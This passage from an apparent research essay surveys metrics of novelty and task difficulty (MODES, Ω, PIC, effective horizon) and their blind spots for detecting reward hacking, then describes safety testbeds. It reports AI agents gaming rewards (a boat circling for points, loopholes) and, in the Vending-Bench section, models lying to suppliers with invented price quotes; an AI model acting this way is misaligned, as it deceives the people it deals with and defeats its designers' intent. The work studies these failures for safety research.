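Let $F$ be the set of components that pass the filter now, $F'$ the set that passed at the previous measurement, and $H$ the set that had ever passed before. Let $m(c)$ be the number of meaningful sites in component $c$, and $P(c)$ its share of the filtered population. Then

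$$\text{change} = |F \setminus F'|, \qquad \text{novelty} = |F \setminus H|,$$

$$\text{complexity} = \max_{c \in F} m(c), \qquad \text{ecology} = -\sum_{c \in F} P(c) \log_2 P(c).$$

Ecology is the Shannon entropy, which is high when there are many components with similar shares.

Suppose that components $a$, $b$ and $c$ now have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, that the previous set was $a$ and $d$, and that $a$, $b$ and $d$ have all appeared before. Change is 2, because $b$ and $c$ were absent last time. Novelty is 1, because only $c$ has never appeared. Ecology is

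$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

If the three components have 12, 9 and 15 meaningful sites, complexity is 15, the largest of the three counts. Component $b$ shows why change and novelty need separate counts. A system that keeps returning to old forms can change forever without producing anything new.

#### Tests on two known systems

Dolson and colleagues ran one test on NK landscapes, a simple model of evolution. An organism is a string of $N$ bits, and each bit's contribution to the organism's success depends on that bit and the next $K$ bits. The standard setting had $N = 20$, $K = 3$, a population of 200, and a 5 percent chance of mutation for each bit. They then varied one condition at a time.

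At the standard setting, change fell almost to zero, and only one run was still producing novelty at the end. Fitness sharing, which penalises organisms for being too similar to others, increased change and was the only treatment that increased ecology. It did not increase novelty by the end, presumably because populations were cycling through genotypes they had already found. Switching between two landscapes every 500 generations caused brief bursts of change.

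Doubling the mutation rate was the only way to reliably sustain novelty, though novelty still declined. Doubling the rate also greatly reduced complexity. Mutation kept pushing organisms off the fitness peaks they had reached, so new lineages survived long enough to pass the filter partly by drift. A high novelty count can therefore reflect noise, as the drop in complexity suggested here.

The other test used Avida, with populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and 30 runs for each condition. In a world that rewarded only efficient copying, complexity rose quickly, then dropped and levelled off as organisms shortened their code. When the world also rewarded logical operations, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Novelty declined slowly in Avida and was almost identical to change, which suggests that organisms rarely returned to earlier forms.

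These results agree with what researchers already knew about both systems. That is a reasonable check on the metrics, but it does not show that they would work where nobody knows the answer. Soros did use an early version to help answer one open question, and found that removing any of three proposed conditions for open-endedness reduced change and novelty in Chromaria.

A behaviour can also be novel under MODES without being unforeseen, because MODES compares it with $H$, everything that has appeared in the run, and not with $L$, the list of behaviours the designers expected. A predictable strategy counts as new the first time an agent uses it.

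### Novel to whom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) includes an observer in its definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be inventions, research papers or the successive policies of an agent in training. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts predicts a later one, number $T$, with error $\ell(t, T)$.

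The sequence is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, a less predictable artifact is always still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T: \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves predictions:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T: \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random noise is not novel because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that the noise gets no less predictable. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays novel but is not learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

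This comes close to what it means to surprise a researcher. The list $L$ only separates expected from unexpected strategies, while prediction error measures how unexpected they are. Learnability adds the requirement that the surprise make sense afterwards. In hide-and-seek, for example, someone who has watched hiders build forts is better placed to guess that seekers will start using ramps. Hughes and colleagues also suggest testing directly how well people can predict the system.

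The formal definition still admits trivial systems. Imagine a point that moves one step left or right at random at every moment. The best prediction of its position at time $T$ is wherever it was at time $t$, and the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)] = T - t.$$

For fixed $t$ the error grows with $T$, so the walk is novel. For fixed $T$ it shrinks as $t$ increases, so the walk is also learnable. A random walk therefore passes the test. Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody cares where the point is, and that the observer should measure errors about something more interesting. But then the result of the test depends mostly on the choice of error measure.

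The choice of observer matters just as much. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go and judged programs by how they fared against it would never find a Go program novel. An average player might find the same program novel for a while, then stop learning from it because its style had become too strange. How long the system is observed also matters. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, kept producing novelty for about a month, then levelled off because both the task space and the agent's network were limited. These limits resemble the two that had to rise together in Geb.

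The definition has two gaps when applied to safety. First, Hughes and colleagues warn that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". They cite strategies that beat strong Go programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, but that self-play had not prepared the programs for. A system can therefore keep surprising its observers without discovering a simple exploit. Second, learnability applies to a sequence, so a single surprise unrelated to anything before it, such as the StarCraft agents' escape across the border, contributes nothing to it. That surprise may still be what a safety researcher needs to know about.

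### Ω for Boolean networks

A Boolean network is a set of switches that turn one another on and off according to rules. Biologists use them as simple models of gene regulation. If the rules are fixed and involve no chance, the network must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever.

In December 2025, researchers proposed a measure for networks that settle into one cycle, leave it and settle into another. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, define it for a run of $T$ steps as

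$$\Omega(T) = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_j d_j k_j,$$

where $k_j$ is the length of cycle $j$ and $d_j$ the time that the network spends in it. A network that stays in one cycle has an Ω close to $k/T$, which shrinks towards zero in a long run. One that jumps to a new state at every step has $T$ "cycles" with $d = k = 1$, so Ω is $1/T$ and also vanishes. Only a network that keeps finding long-lasting patterns can score well.

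López-Díaz and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 100 switches at each level of connectivity, running each network for a million steps. With fixed rules, Ω stayed near zero. In regular networks with few connections, Ω was highest when the network occasionally switched at random between sets of rules. With many connections, it was highest when some rules depended on whether any or all of certain other switches were on. In irregular networks that updated at random times, switching between sets of rules barely increased Ω.

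The way they detect cycles raises a doubt about these results. When a network returns to an earlier state, the program sets $k$ to the number of steps since that state first appeared. Suppose that a network comes to rest in a single state near the start of the run, leaves, returns half a million steps later and stays for 100,000 steps. The true cycle length is 1, but the program records 500,000, so the visit adds

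$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 500{,}000}{(10^6)^2} = 0.05.$$

A network that rests in one state for the whole run scores only about 0.000001. A high Ω may therefore partly reflect returns to old patterns rather than novelty. Networks that switch between a few sets of rules seem especially likely to return to old patterns.

López-Díaz and colleagues also show that Ω must fall to zero in any network with a fixed, finite number of states if it runs long enough. They therefore present Ω as a measure of what happens within a limited period, not as proof of open-endedness.

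### Multi-scale path divergence

Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, measure how differently the parts of a system behave and how that variation is organised in time. For each short period, they compare the movements of many pairs of parts and average the differences. This gives a series of values, $h$. They then average $h$ over longer and longer blocks of time and measure how much it changes from each block length to the next. In simplified form, multi-scale path divergence is the average over block lengths $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$ of

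$$\frac{\lVert h_{r_j} - h_{r_{j+1}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{r_j} \rVert^2 + \eta^2},$$

where the small constant $\eta$ prevents weak signals from producing large scores.

If half the particles always move fast and half always move slowly, $h$ is high but constant, and the score is zero. In tests with artificial data, motionless particles scored zero and random motion scored about 0.00003. Particles that changed speed at different times scored high, but the score was low when every particle changed speed at once. A cloud that split into separate groups scored highest.

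The score does not depend on whether anything is new, so a clock that repeats the same two states can score well above zero. Suppose that $h$ alternates forever between 0 and 2. Averaging it in pairs always gives 1, so each value differs from its average by 1. The mean square of the original series is 2, and the first comparison gives $1/2$ if $\eta$ is negligible.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues also searched for artificial-world settings that would score highly. The settings they chose beat typical random ones in nine of ten groups of runs in Flow-Lenia, a world of moving patterns with constant total mass, and in all seven groups in a world of interacting particles. These results show that a search can raise the score, but they provide little evidence about whether the score is useful.

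Their more interesting claim is that high-scoring systems depend more on early contact between distant regions, which they connect with a physical theory of living systems. The abstract presents this as established and says it also holds in both of the other worlds they used. However, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level in either of the two worlds where they tested it ($p = 0.055$ and $0.063$), and they did not test it in the third. They also planned to test whether raising the score produces ecological richness, but found no way to measure this.

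### Units fixed before the run

In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) raise an objection that applies to all these measures. Researchers can gather statistics only about kinds of entity they specified in advance, so they may not recognise a new kind when it appears.

This is less of a problem for new examples of a known kind. Researchers can count genotypes without listing them all beforehand. A program that counted different boat routes in CoastRunners would have registered circling, even though nobody had thought of it. But a program that counted downloads from OpenAI's package service would have recorded heavier traffic and missed the first message between agents. In Taylor's terms, fixed units can capture exploratory novelty but will often miss transformational novelty.

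Recording everything in as much detail as possible leads to the opposite error, which is to count trivial differences as novelty. The agent that watched water and flowers in *Pokémon Red* saw a stream of new screens while nothing of interest happened. Packard and colleagues describe a system that Hintze deliberately designed to have the same fault. It continually produces new entities that are all statistically much alike. Coarse units hide too much. In Chromaria, the count of body colours reached its maximum in the runs where organisms lost the ability to settle. Bedau and colleagues accept that the choice of unit may even change a system's class, for example when researchers count behaviours instead of genes.

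Researchers often start evolution in a small part of a very large space of possible entities, which postpones the problem until evolution exhausts the space. Another approach is to learn the units from the data. Packard and colleagues describe a study in which an algorithm searched a stream of patents for clusters of related inventions. A cluster counted as new when the statistical evidence for it was strong enough, so nobody had to name future industries in advance. This is the most convincing answer so far, although the algorithm could find only patterns that show up in patents.

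The same objection applies to the other measures. Ω depends on which variables are chosen to make up a state, and multi-scale path divergence depends on which parts are chosen and how they are compared. The definition by Hughes and colleagues lets the observer learn, but it requires the observer to fix the error measure before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system and be surprised by something else. The observer must therefore decide what is worth predicting before seeing what the system can do.

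### What to count in a trained agent

The experiments behind these metrics studied evolving populations and other simulated systems, not reward hacking by trained agents, so everything below about adapting the metrics is inference.

The policy itself would be a poor component. Training changes a neural network's parameters at every update, so nearly every saved version would count as new, even if the agent behaved exactly as before. Channon had a similar problem in Geb, where many mutations changed a gene without changing what it did, and had to leave the most changeable parts of each gene out of the count. Complete records of an agent's actions would have the same problem, because two ordinary races in CoastRunners will differ in many small ways.

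A better way to tell strategies apart would be to adapt the MODES test for meaningful sites, which disables parts of a genome. Researchers could disable features of the environment instead and see whether the agent's score falls. Two agents would share a strategy if they depended on the same features. If the targets in CoastRunners stopped reappearing, a circling boat would lose almost all its points and a racing boat would lose none. This would group strategies by how they work, which people also need to know to patch them. But an agent might do badly simply because the altered environment is unfamiliar, and researchers can disable only features they have thought of.

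They could also ask a language model to read transcripts and group them by strategy, much as the algorithm grouped patents. This might reveal kinds of strategy that nobody had listed, but it would miss anything the transcripts left out, and the model might put an unfamiliar strategy in a familiar group.

A shadow run could be a copy of the agent trained for the same number of updates but with its rewards shuffled between attempts. Behaviour that became common in the copy would have spread for reasons other than the reward it earned. As in Geb, the copy would drift away from the real agent, so researchers would have to reset it regularly to match.

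The persistence filter needs the most caution. A lineage that soon dies out is unimportant in evolution, but an agent's escape from its sandbox matters even if it happens only once. A filter strict enough to remove noise would probably remove the escape too, so researchers would have to examine what it discards.

No choice of component can distinguish a long pause in novelty from its end. If the phases of hide-and-seek were the components, the novelty count would have stayed at zero between ramp defence and box surfing, a period more than twice as long as all the training before it. For most of that time, the count would have supported the designers' belief that no further phase would come.

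## Measuring an environment with information theory

Novelty metrics can only count what agents have already done. Some researchers instead try to measure the environment itself, by working out how much an agent would have to know, or how long it would have to search, to score well in it. If one of these numbers measured richness, designers could compare environments before training an agent in any of them.

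Several of the measures use two quantities from information theory. Entropy, the quantity behind the ecology metric in MODES, measures uncertainty. If a random quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If a prize is equally likely to be behind any of eight doors, the entropy of its position is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, or $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats.

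Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\text{MI}(X; Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose someone truthfully reveals whether the prize is behind one of the first four doors. Four doors remain possible, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the hint carried 1 bit.

### The bit-equivalent

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, use mutual information to define an open-ended environment. They work with bandits, very simple environments in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action, or "arm", and receives a reward. The average rewards depend on a quantity $\theta$ that the agent doesn't know, and the agent's actions don't change these averages.

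The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs in order to choose actions with an expected reward of at least $\rho$:

$$\beta(\rho) = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} \text{MI}(\theta; A).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's choice and $r_\theta(A)$ is its average payout. Suppose that one of eight arms always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Guessing earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing the right arm, which takes 2.08 nats. Being right half the time is much cheaper:

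$$\ln 8 - \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 7 \approx 0.41 \text{ nats}.$$

Reaching a given reward level in an eight-armed bandit never requires more than $\ln 8$ nats of information, because that is enough to identify any of the arms. The agent may learn far more than this, but it can't use the excess. If payouts are noiseless and can be arbitrary decimal numbers, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits, but the agent still has only eight arms to choose from.

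To define open-endedness, Zhu and Van Roy take the expected reward an agent earns at each step, convert it to its bit-equivalent, and average over the first $T$ steps. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow in proportion to $T$. In such an environment there is always more to learn that will improve the reward. The definition by Hughes and colleagues requires novelty and learnability but doesn't require the agent to improve at anything.

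Having infinitely many actions is not enough. Suppose there are infinitely many arms whose average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution. All untried arms look alike, so after $T$ pulls the agent can tell at most $T$ arms apart, and naming the best of them takes at most $\ln T$ nats. That is 13.8 nats after a million pulls, and a second million adds only 0.7. Growth this slow fails the test, even if average payouts have no upper limit.

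Unlimited rewards are not enough either. Suppose a machine has a dial that gives $n$ points when set to $n$. An agent can get as many points as it likes by turning the dial up, without finding anything out first, so the bit-equivalent of every reward level is zero.

### An endless row of switches

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that does meet their definition. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The values are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 percent of switches are worth turning on. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise.

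Suppose that someone tells the agent which of the first $m$ switches have positive values, and the agent turns on exactly those. Each switch then adds about 0.083 to the expected reward, and knowing its sign takes about 0.44 nats. With 12 switches, the expected reward is about 1, and the information comes to

$$12 \times 0.437 \approx 5.25 \text{ nats}.$$

This is only an upper bound on the bit-equivalent, because the agent could use information more efficiently. If it knew only which of the first 32 switches were worth more than 1, it would earn about the same reward with about 3.5 nats of information. But Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats. An expected reward of 100 therefore requires at least 200 nats, and the information required grows without limit as expected reward increases.

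Open-ended learning depends on the agent as well as the environment, because the agent must keep widening what it tries to learn. An agent that only ever considers the first $M$ switches can never exceed $M \ln 2$ nats, however long it trains. Thompson sampling is a standard method in which the agent draws a plausible set of values from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. It has the opposite problem, because among infinitely many untried switches, infinitely many will look worth turning on. A version that starts with a few switches and gradually includes more does achieve open-ended learning.

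Rewards need not be unlimited for an environment to be open-ended. In a variant of the switch bandit, a function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The bit-equivalent then satisfies

$$\beta(\rho) \ge 2 \ln \frac{1}{1 - \rho} - 2 \ln 2.$$

Reaching an expected reward of 0.99 takes at least 7.8 nats of information, and reaching 0.999 takes at least 12.4. An agent whose score has almost levelled off may therefore still be learning, since the last small gains may require a lot of new information.

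This definition is hard to apply to the environments where researchers have found misaligned strategies, because it was made for bandits. In a bandit, no action affects what happens later, which rules out boat races, forts and message boards. Zhu and Van Roy name environments with changing states as an important next step. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related quantity for such environments, the mutual information between the states an agent encounters and the actions it takes. In both environments tested, policies with higher mutual information earned higher returns. But some unintended strategies need very little. For example, the Chromarians that settled at a fixed heading passed their test without responding to the ground at all.

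Another problem is that $\theta$ represents only what the designer is uncertain about, so the calculation leaves out any missing rule the designer has overlooked. An endless supply of switches gives an agent only more of the same, which in Taylor's terms is exploratory novelty.

### Policy information capacity

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, propose two metrics that researchers can estimate for ordinary reinforcement learning tasks without training an agent. The method is to create many neural networks with random weights, let each one control the agent for many episodes, and record the return, which is the total reward in an episode. With $S$ for the return and $W$ for the weights, policy information capacity (PIC) is

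$$\text{PIC} = \text{MI}(S; W) = H(S) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(S \mid W = w)].$$

PIC is high when different policies get different returns and each policy gets nearly the same return every time. A learning algorithm can then easily distinguish better policies from worse ones. PIC is zero if every policy scores zero or if the score depends only on luck.

A policy can also be reliably bad, which raises PIC without helping anyone solve the task. Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) therefore replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable $O$, which indicates whether an episode counts as optimal. An episode with return $s$ counts with probability

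$$P(O = 1) = e^{(s - s_{\max})/\eta},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. Episodes that reach it always count, and the others count less often the further they fall short. The constant $\eta$ sets how strict this is, and Furuta and colleagues choose the value that makes POIC as large as possible.

They tested the metrics on 12 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated figure walk. They used 56 kinds of policy network, with 1,000 sets of random weights for each, and ran every policy for 1,000 episodes. They measured how hard each task was by averaging the results of many learning algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with these averages, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns, an earlier proposal. Because there were only 12 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for POIC's correlation is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.94.

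Furuta and colleagues consider their measure's biggest limitation to be that it depends on the choice of random policies. The weights they draw cover only a region of possible policies, and training may soon take an agent outside it.

### Six robot-arm tasks

*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both metrics on tasks whose order of difficulty was already clear. In each task, a robot arm had 50 steps to reach a random target. The first arm had one link 1 metre long, the second had one link 1.65 metres long, and the third had two links with a combined length of 1.65 metres. A longer link is harder to control because it magnifies errors in the joint's angle. Two links are harder still because the joints have to work together.

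Each arm had two versions of the task. In the dense version, the penalty at each step shrank as the arm approached the target. In the sparse version, the arm lost a point at every step unless it was within 5 centimetres of the target. The researchers trained a standard learning algorithm on all six tasks. As they expected, it learned more slowly with the harder arms and with sparse rewards. It could not solve the sparse two-link task without an additional technique.

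They then ran 10,000 random policies on each task. Higher values should mean an easier task:

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.0026 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.0041 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.0007 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 0.0020 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 0.0012 |
| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

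PIC ranks the dense-reward tasks in exactly the wrong order. According to POIC, the long single link is easier than the short one when rewards are dense, and the two-link arm is easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones. Both metrics rank the three sparse-reward tasks correctly.

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that the random policies are the cause. With dense rewards, none of them had an average return close to the maximum, so the sample probably covered mainly poor policies. An agent moves towards better policies as it trains, but the sample doesn't change. They propose repeating the measurement around the agent's current policy at intervals during training, though the result would then depend on the learning algorithm.

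The way the metrics are estimated may also have contributed. The method sorts returns into 100,000 bins to calculate their entropy. Suppose that the choice of policy makes no difference and returns spread evenly over all the bins, so that the true PIC is zero. The pooled returns of 10,000 policies with 500 episodes each would fill the bins and have an entropy of about $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$. A single policy has only 500 returns, nearly all in different bins, so its entropy would appear to be about $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. The estimated PIC would be

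$$11.5 - 6.2 = 5.3$$

instead of zero. An error of this kind could account for much of the PIC of about 4 in the dense tasks. In the sparse tasks, returns can take only 51 values, which limits the error to roughly 0.05, but the PIC values there are hardly larger than that.

POIC has a smaller version of the same problem. With 500 episodes per policy, chance differences between policies can produce an estimate of about 0.001 when the true value is zero. Both values for the two-link arm are below this, so their order may be due to chance. Nkhumise and colleagues found that the differences between tasks were statistically significant when they resampled their data, but resampling doesn't remove an error that affects every sample in the same way. So it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the metrics and how much from the estimates. Either way, a designer who relied on the published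 procedure would have misjudged these simple tasks.

### How much search a good score takes

PIC and POIC summarise a whole population of random policies in one number. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, asks how many policies someone would have to try. The procedure draws policies at random, with simple ones more likely than complex ones. It finds the smallest number $N$ that gives an even chance of including a policy close to the best, within a chosen tolerance. The difficulty is

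$$D = \log_2 N,$$

so a difficulty of 8 means trying 256 policies. Reading the relationship in the other direction gives an environment response curve, which shows the reward to expect at each level of ability. Here ability simply means how many policies an agent can try, on the same logarithmic scale. Psychologists use similar curves to show how people of different ability do on a test question.

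Hernández-Orallo tried this on a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that updates every cell at each step. The agent can walk along the ring and alter the cell it occupies, and it earns more reward when there are more 1s nearby. Of the four rules in the study, rule 164 creates the simplest patterns, but with a tolerance of 25 percent it was the hardest in samples of both 1,900 and 9,500 policies. How complicated a world looks can therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to score well in.

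The results for rule 110 show a weakness in the method. One undiscovered strategy can make an environment look much easier than it is, because difficulty is measured against the highest known reward. With a tolerance of 25 percent, rule 110's difficulty was 3.1 in the smaller sample, or about nine policies, and 8.9 in the larger sample, or about 470. The environment was the same, but the larger sample contained a better policy, which raised the highest known reward from 0.74 to 0.81. Coming within 25 percent of the best then required a reward of about 0.75, more than any policy in the smaller sample had earned.

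#### The effective horizon

Trying policies at random is a poor way to search because it ignores rewards along the way. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures difficulty for an agent that does use them. Its measure, the effective horizon, is roughly how many steps ahead the agent must plan exhaustively if it evaluates everything after that by acting at random.

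They define it through a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions, follows each one with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this $m$ times. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With $A$ possible actions and $T$ steps per episode, the whole procedure uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience. If $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy, the effective horizon is

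$$h = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right),$$

and the total experience is $T^2 A^h$.

$h$ is about as long as the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, but it is short and barely depends on the episode's length if every correct action earns one. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, $h$ is at most 10.2. With three possible actions, this reduces the experience required from a worst case of about $10^{25}$ steps to about 180 million. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million.

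Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 environments, mostly short versions of video games. Estimates of required experience based on it correlated at 0.81 with the amount PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed, counting only environments that the algorithm solved. In 104 of the environments, an agent could act perfectly by always choosing the action that worked best when followed by random actions. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

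These environments were deterministic. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. A learning algorithm based on the same idea did as well as PPO and DQN in 85 percent of the environments that both had solved, and it never succeeded where both had failed.

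The effective horizon also depends on what the agent already knows. When Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the random actions with those of a policy trained on human play or a similar game, the new horizon predicted fairly well how much starting from that policy would help PPO. The same environment can therefore have a shorter horizon for an experienced agent than for a beginner, which may be why weaker agents missed the Oracle exploit in NetHack.

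Calculating the horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment's states and what each action does in them. Some of the tables for the 155 environments had tens of millions of states, and nobody could write one for a network of real servers. The table also leaves out how the agent perceives the world. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) found that the same environment could be much harder or easier depending on whether the agent received a list of numbers or an image. Other measures based on such tables predicted performance poorly on their own.

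### Adding a loophole

None of these studies tested what a loophole does to the measurements, but a small example makes it clear. Suppose that every episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that a given policy always gets the same result. Then $H(S \mid W) = 0$, and PIC is simply the entropy of the return. If a fraction $p$ of random policies succeeds,

$$\text{PIC} = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p).$$

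Let 1 in 16 policies succeed in the way the designers intended, which gives a PIC of 0.34 bits. Now add a loophole that another 4 in 16 policies hit by accident. The fraction that succeeds rises to 5 in 16, and PIC rises to 0.90 bits. The table shows these cases and a few others:

| Succeed as intended | Succeed through the loophole | PIC in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | None | 0.34 |
| 1 in 16 | 4 in 16 | 0.90 |
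| 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.34 |
| 8 in 16 | None | 1.00 |
| 8 in 16 | 4 in 16 | 0.81 |

POIC gives the same values here, because the best choice of $\eta$ counts an episode as optimal only if it succeeds.

In the second row, the task looks easier than before because more policies earn the reward, but four out of five successes are now misaligned. Furuta and colleagues suggest using the metrics to choose between reward functions without training, so a designer who picked the reward function with the highest PIC could end up choosing the one with the most accessible loophole. The last two rows show that a loophole can also lower PIC and make the task look harder, because PIC is highest when exactly half the policies succeed.

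The rare loophole in the third row raises PIC by only about 0.000004 bits. A sample of 10,000 random policies would have a 1 percent chance of including it. Yet a strong agent may find it easily. Odds of one in a million are about the same as those of guessing 20 two-way choices correctly in a row, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. If the agent gets some sign of progress after each correct choice, it can learn the choices one at a time, with a few attempts for each. An agent that already knows the sequence doesn't need to search.

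The response curve gives more weight to rare strategies if they score higher than the intended behaviour. A loophole that one policy in a million exploits would add a step to the curve at an ability of about 19.4, which corresponds to the roughly 693,000 policies a researcher would have to sample to see it. The effective horizon measures how hard it is to learn the highest-scoring policy, which in CoastRunners would be to circle in the lagoon.

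An extra action can even reduce the bit-equivalent of a reward to zero. If the bandit with one good arm among eight gains a ninth arm that, because of a fault, pays 1 every time, an agent can earn 1 on every pull without knowing which of the original arms is good. The bit-equivalent of that reward then drops from 2.08 nats to zero. Extra actions can lower the bit-equivalent of a given reward but cannot raise it, because they give the agent more ways to earn it. Adding the dial that pays any number of points to the endless row of switches would stop that environment from being open-ended, since the agent would have no reason to learn about the switches.

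All of these measures describe how hard it is to learn to score well. They take the score as given, which Furuta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote advising designers to choose a reward that is easy to optimise and also reflects true success. The measures have no term for $V$, what the designers actually want, so if 4 in 16 random policies succeeded as intended and only 1 in 16 used the loophole, PIC would still be 0.90 bits. Distinguishing that environment from the one in the second row of the table would require watching what the successful policies do.

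## Building safety testbeds that can still surprise researchers

To watch what agents do, researchers build testbeds, which are environments for studying or provoking unsafe behaviour under observation. Some contain a failure that the researchers planted. In others, agents run a simulated business for a long time, or software creates the environments. These designs are good for different things:

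| Testbed | What it measures well | Where a surprise can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failure | How often agents use a known exploit | Computers and services around the task |
| Long simulation | What agents do over thousands of steps | Replies from suppliers, customers and other agents |
| Generated worlds | Which of many situations expose a weakness | Rules and layouts that nobody wrote |

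### Planted failures

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, is an early set of eight small worlds, each built around a known safety problem. One is a small version of the game CoastRunners, in which a boat can collect reward by moving back and forth over the same tile. In four of the worlds, the agent's reward differs from a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The researchers therefore had both $S$ and $V$ as numbers, which is rare. Two standard learning agents did not solve the worlds satisfactorily.

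No grid is larger than 10 × 10 cells, and the researchers wrote every rule. They could in principle work out everything an agent might do, so these worlds allow few strategies outside $L$, the list of expected behaviours.

Current tests of this kind use language models and ordinary software, such as a Wordle game with a solution file on the same computer. They can measure how often a model uses a strategy, but only if the researchers listed that strategy in advance.

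Scripted tests can still produce large surprises if their surroundings are richer than their tasks, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) takes the opposite approach, giving language models the simple job of running a simulated vending machine for a long time. Each step was easy, but performance often deteriorated as the run went on, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

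The current version is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It looks for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

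Most opportunities for unlisted strategies come from the emails, because a supplier that answers free text will respond to whatever the agent thinks of writing. If the agent could only pick goods from a price list, it would have nobody to deceive.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes many such emails. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the invented quote. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

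Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule will miss lies that leave neither kind of evidence.

The balances give little indication of which models lied:

| Model | Average final balance | Andon Labs saw it lie to suppliers |
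|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Someone looking only at the balance would have seen an improvement and missed the lying. A high balance is not evidence of lying either, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie.

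### Price cartels

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs expected price wars and allowed the agents to collaborate, so an agreement on prices was close to what the designers had in mind. The aftermath of one agreement was harder to predict.

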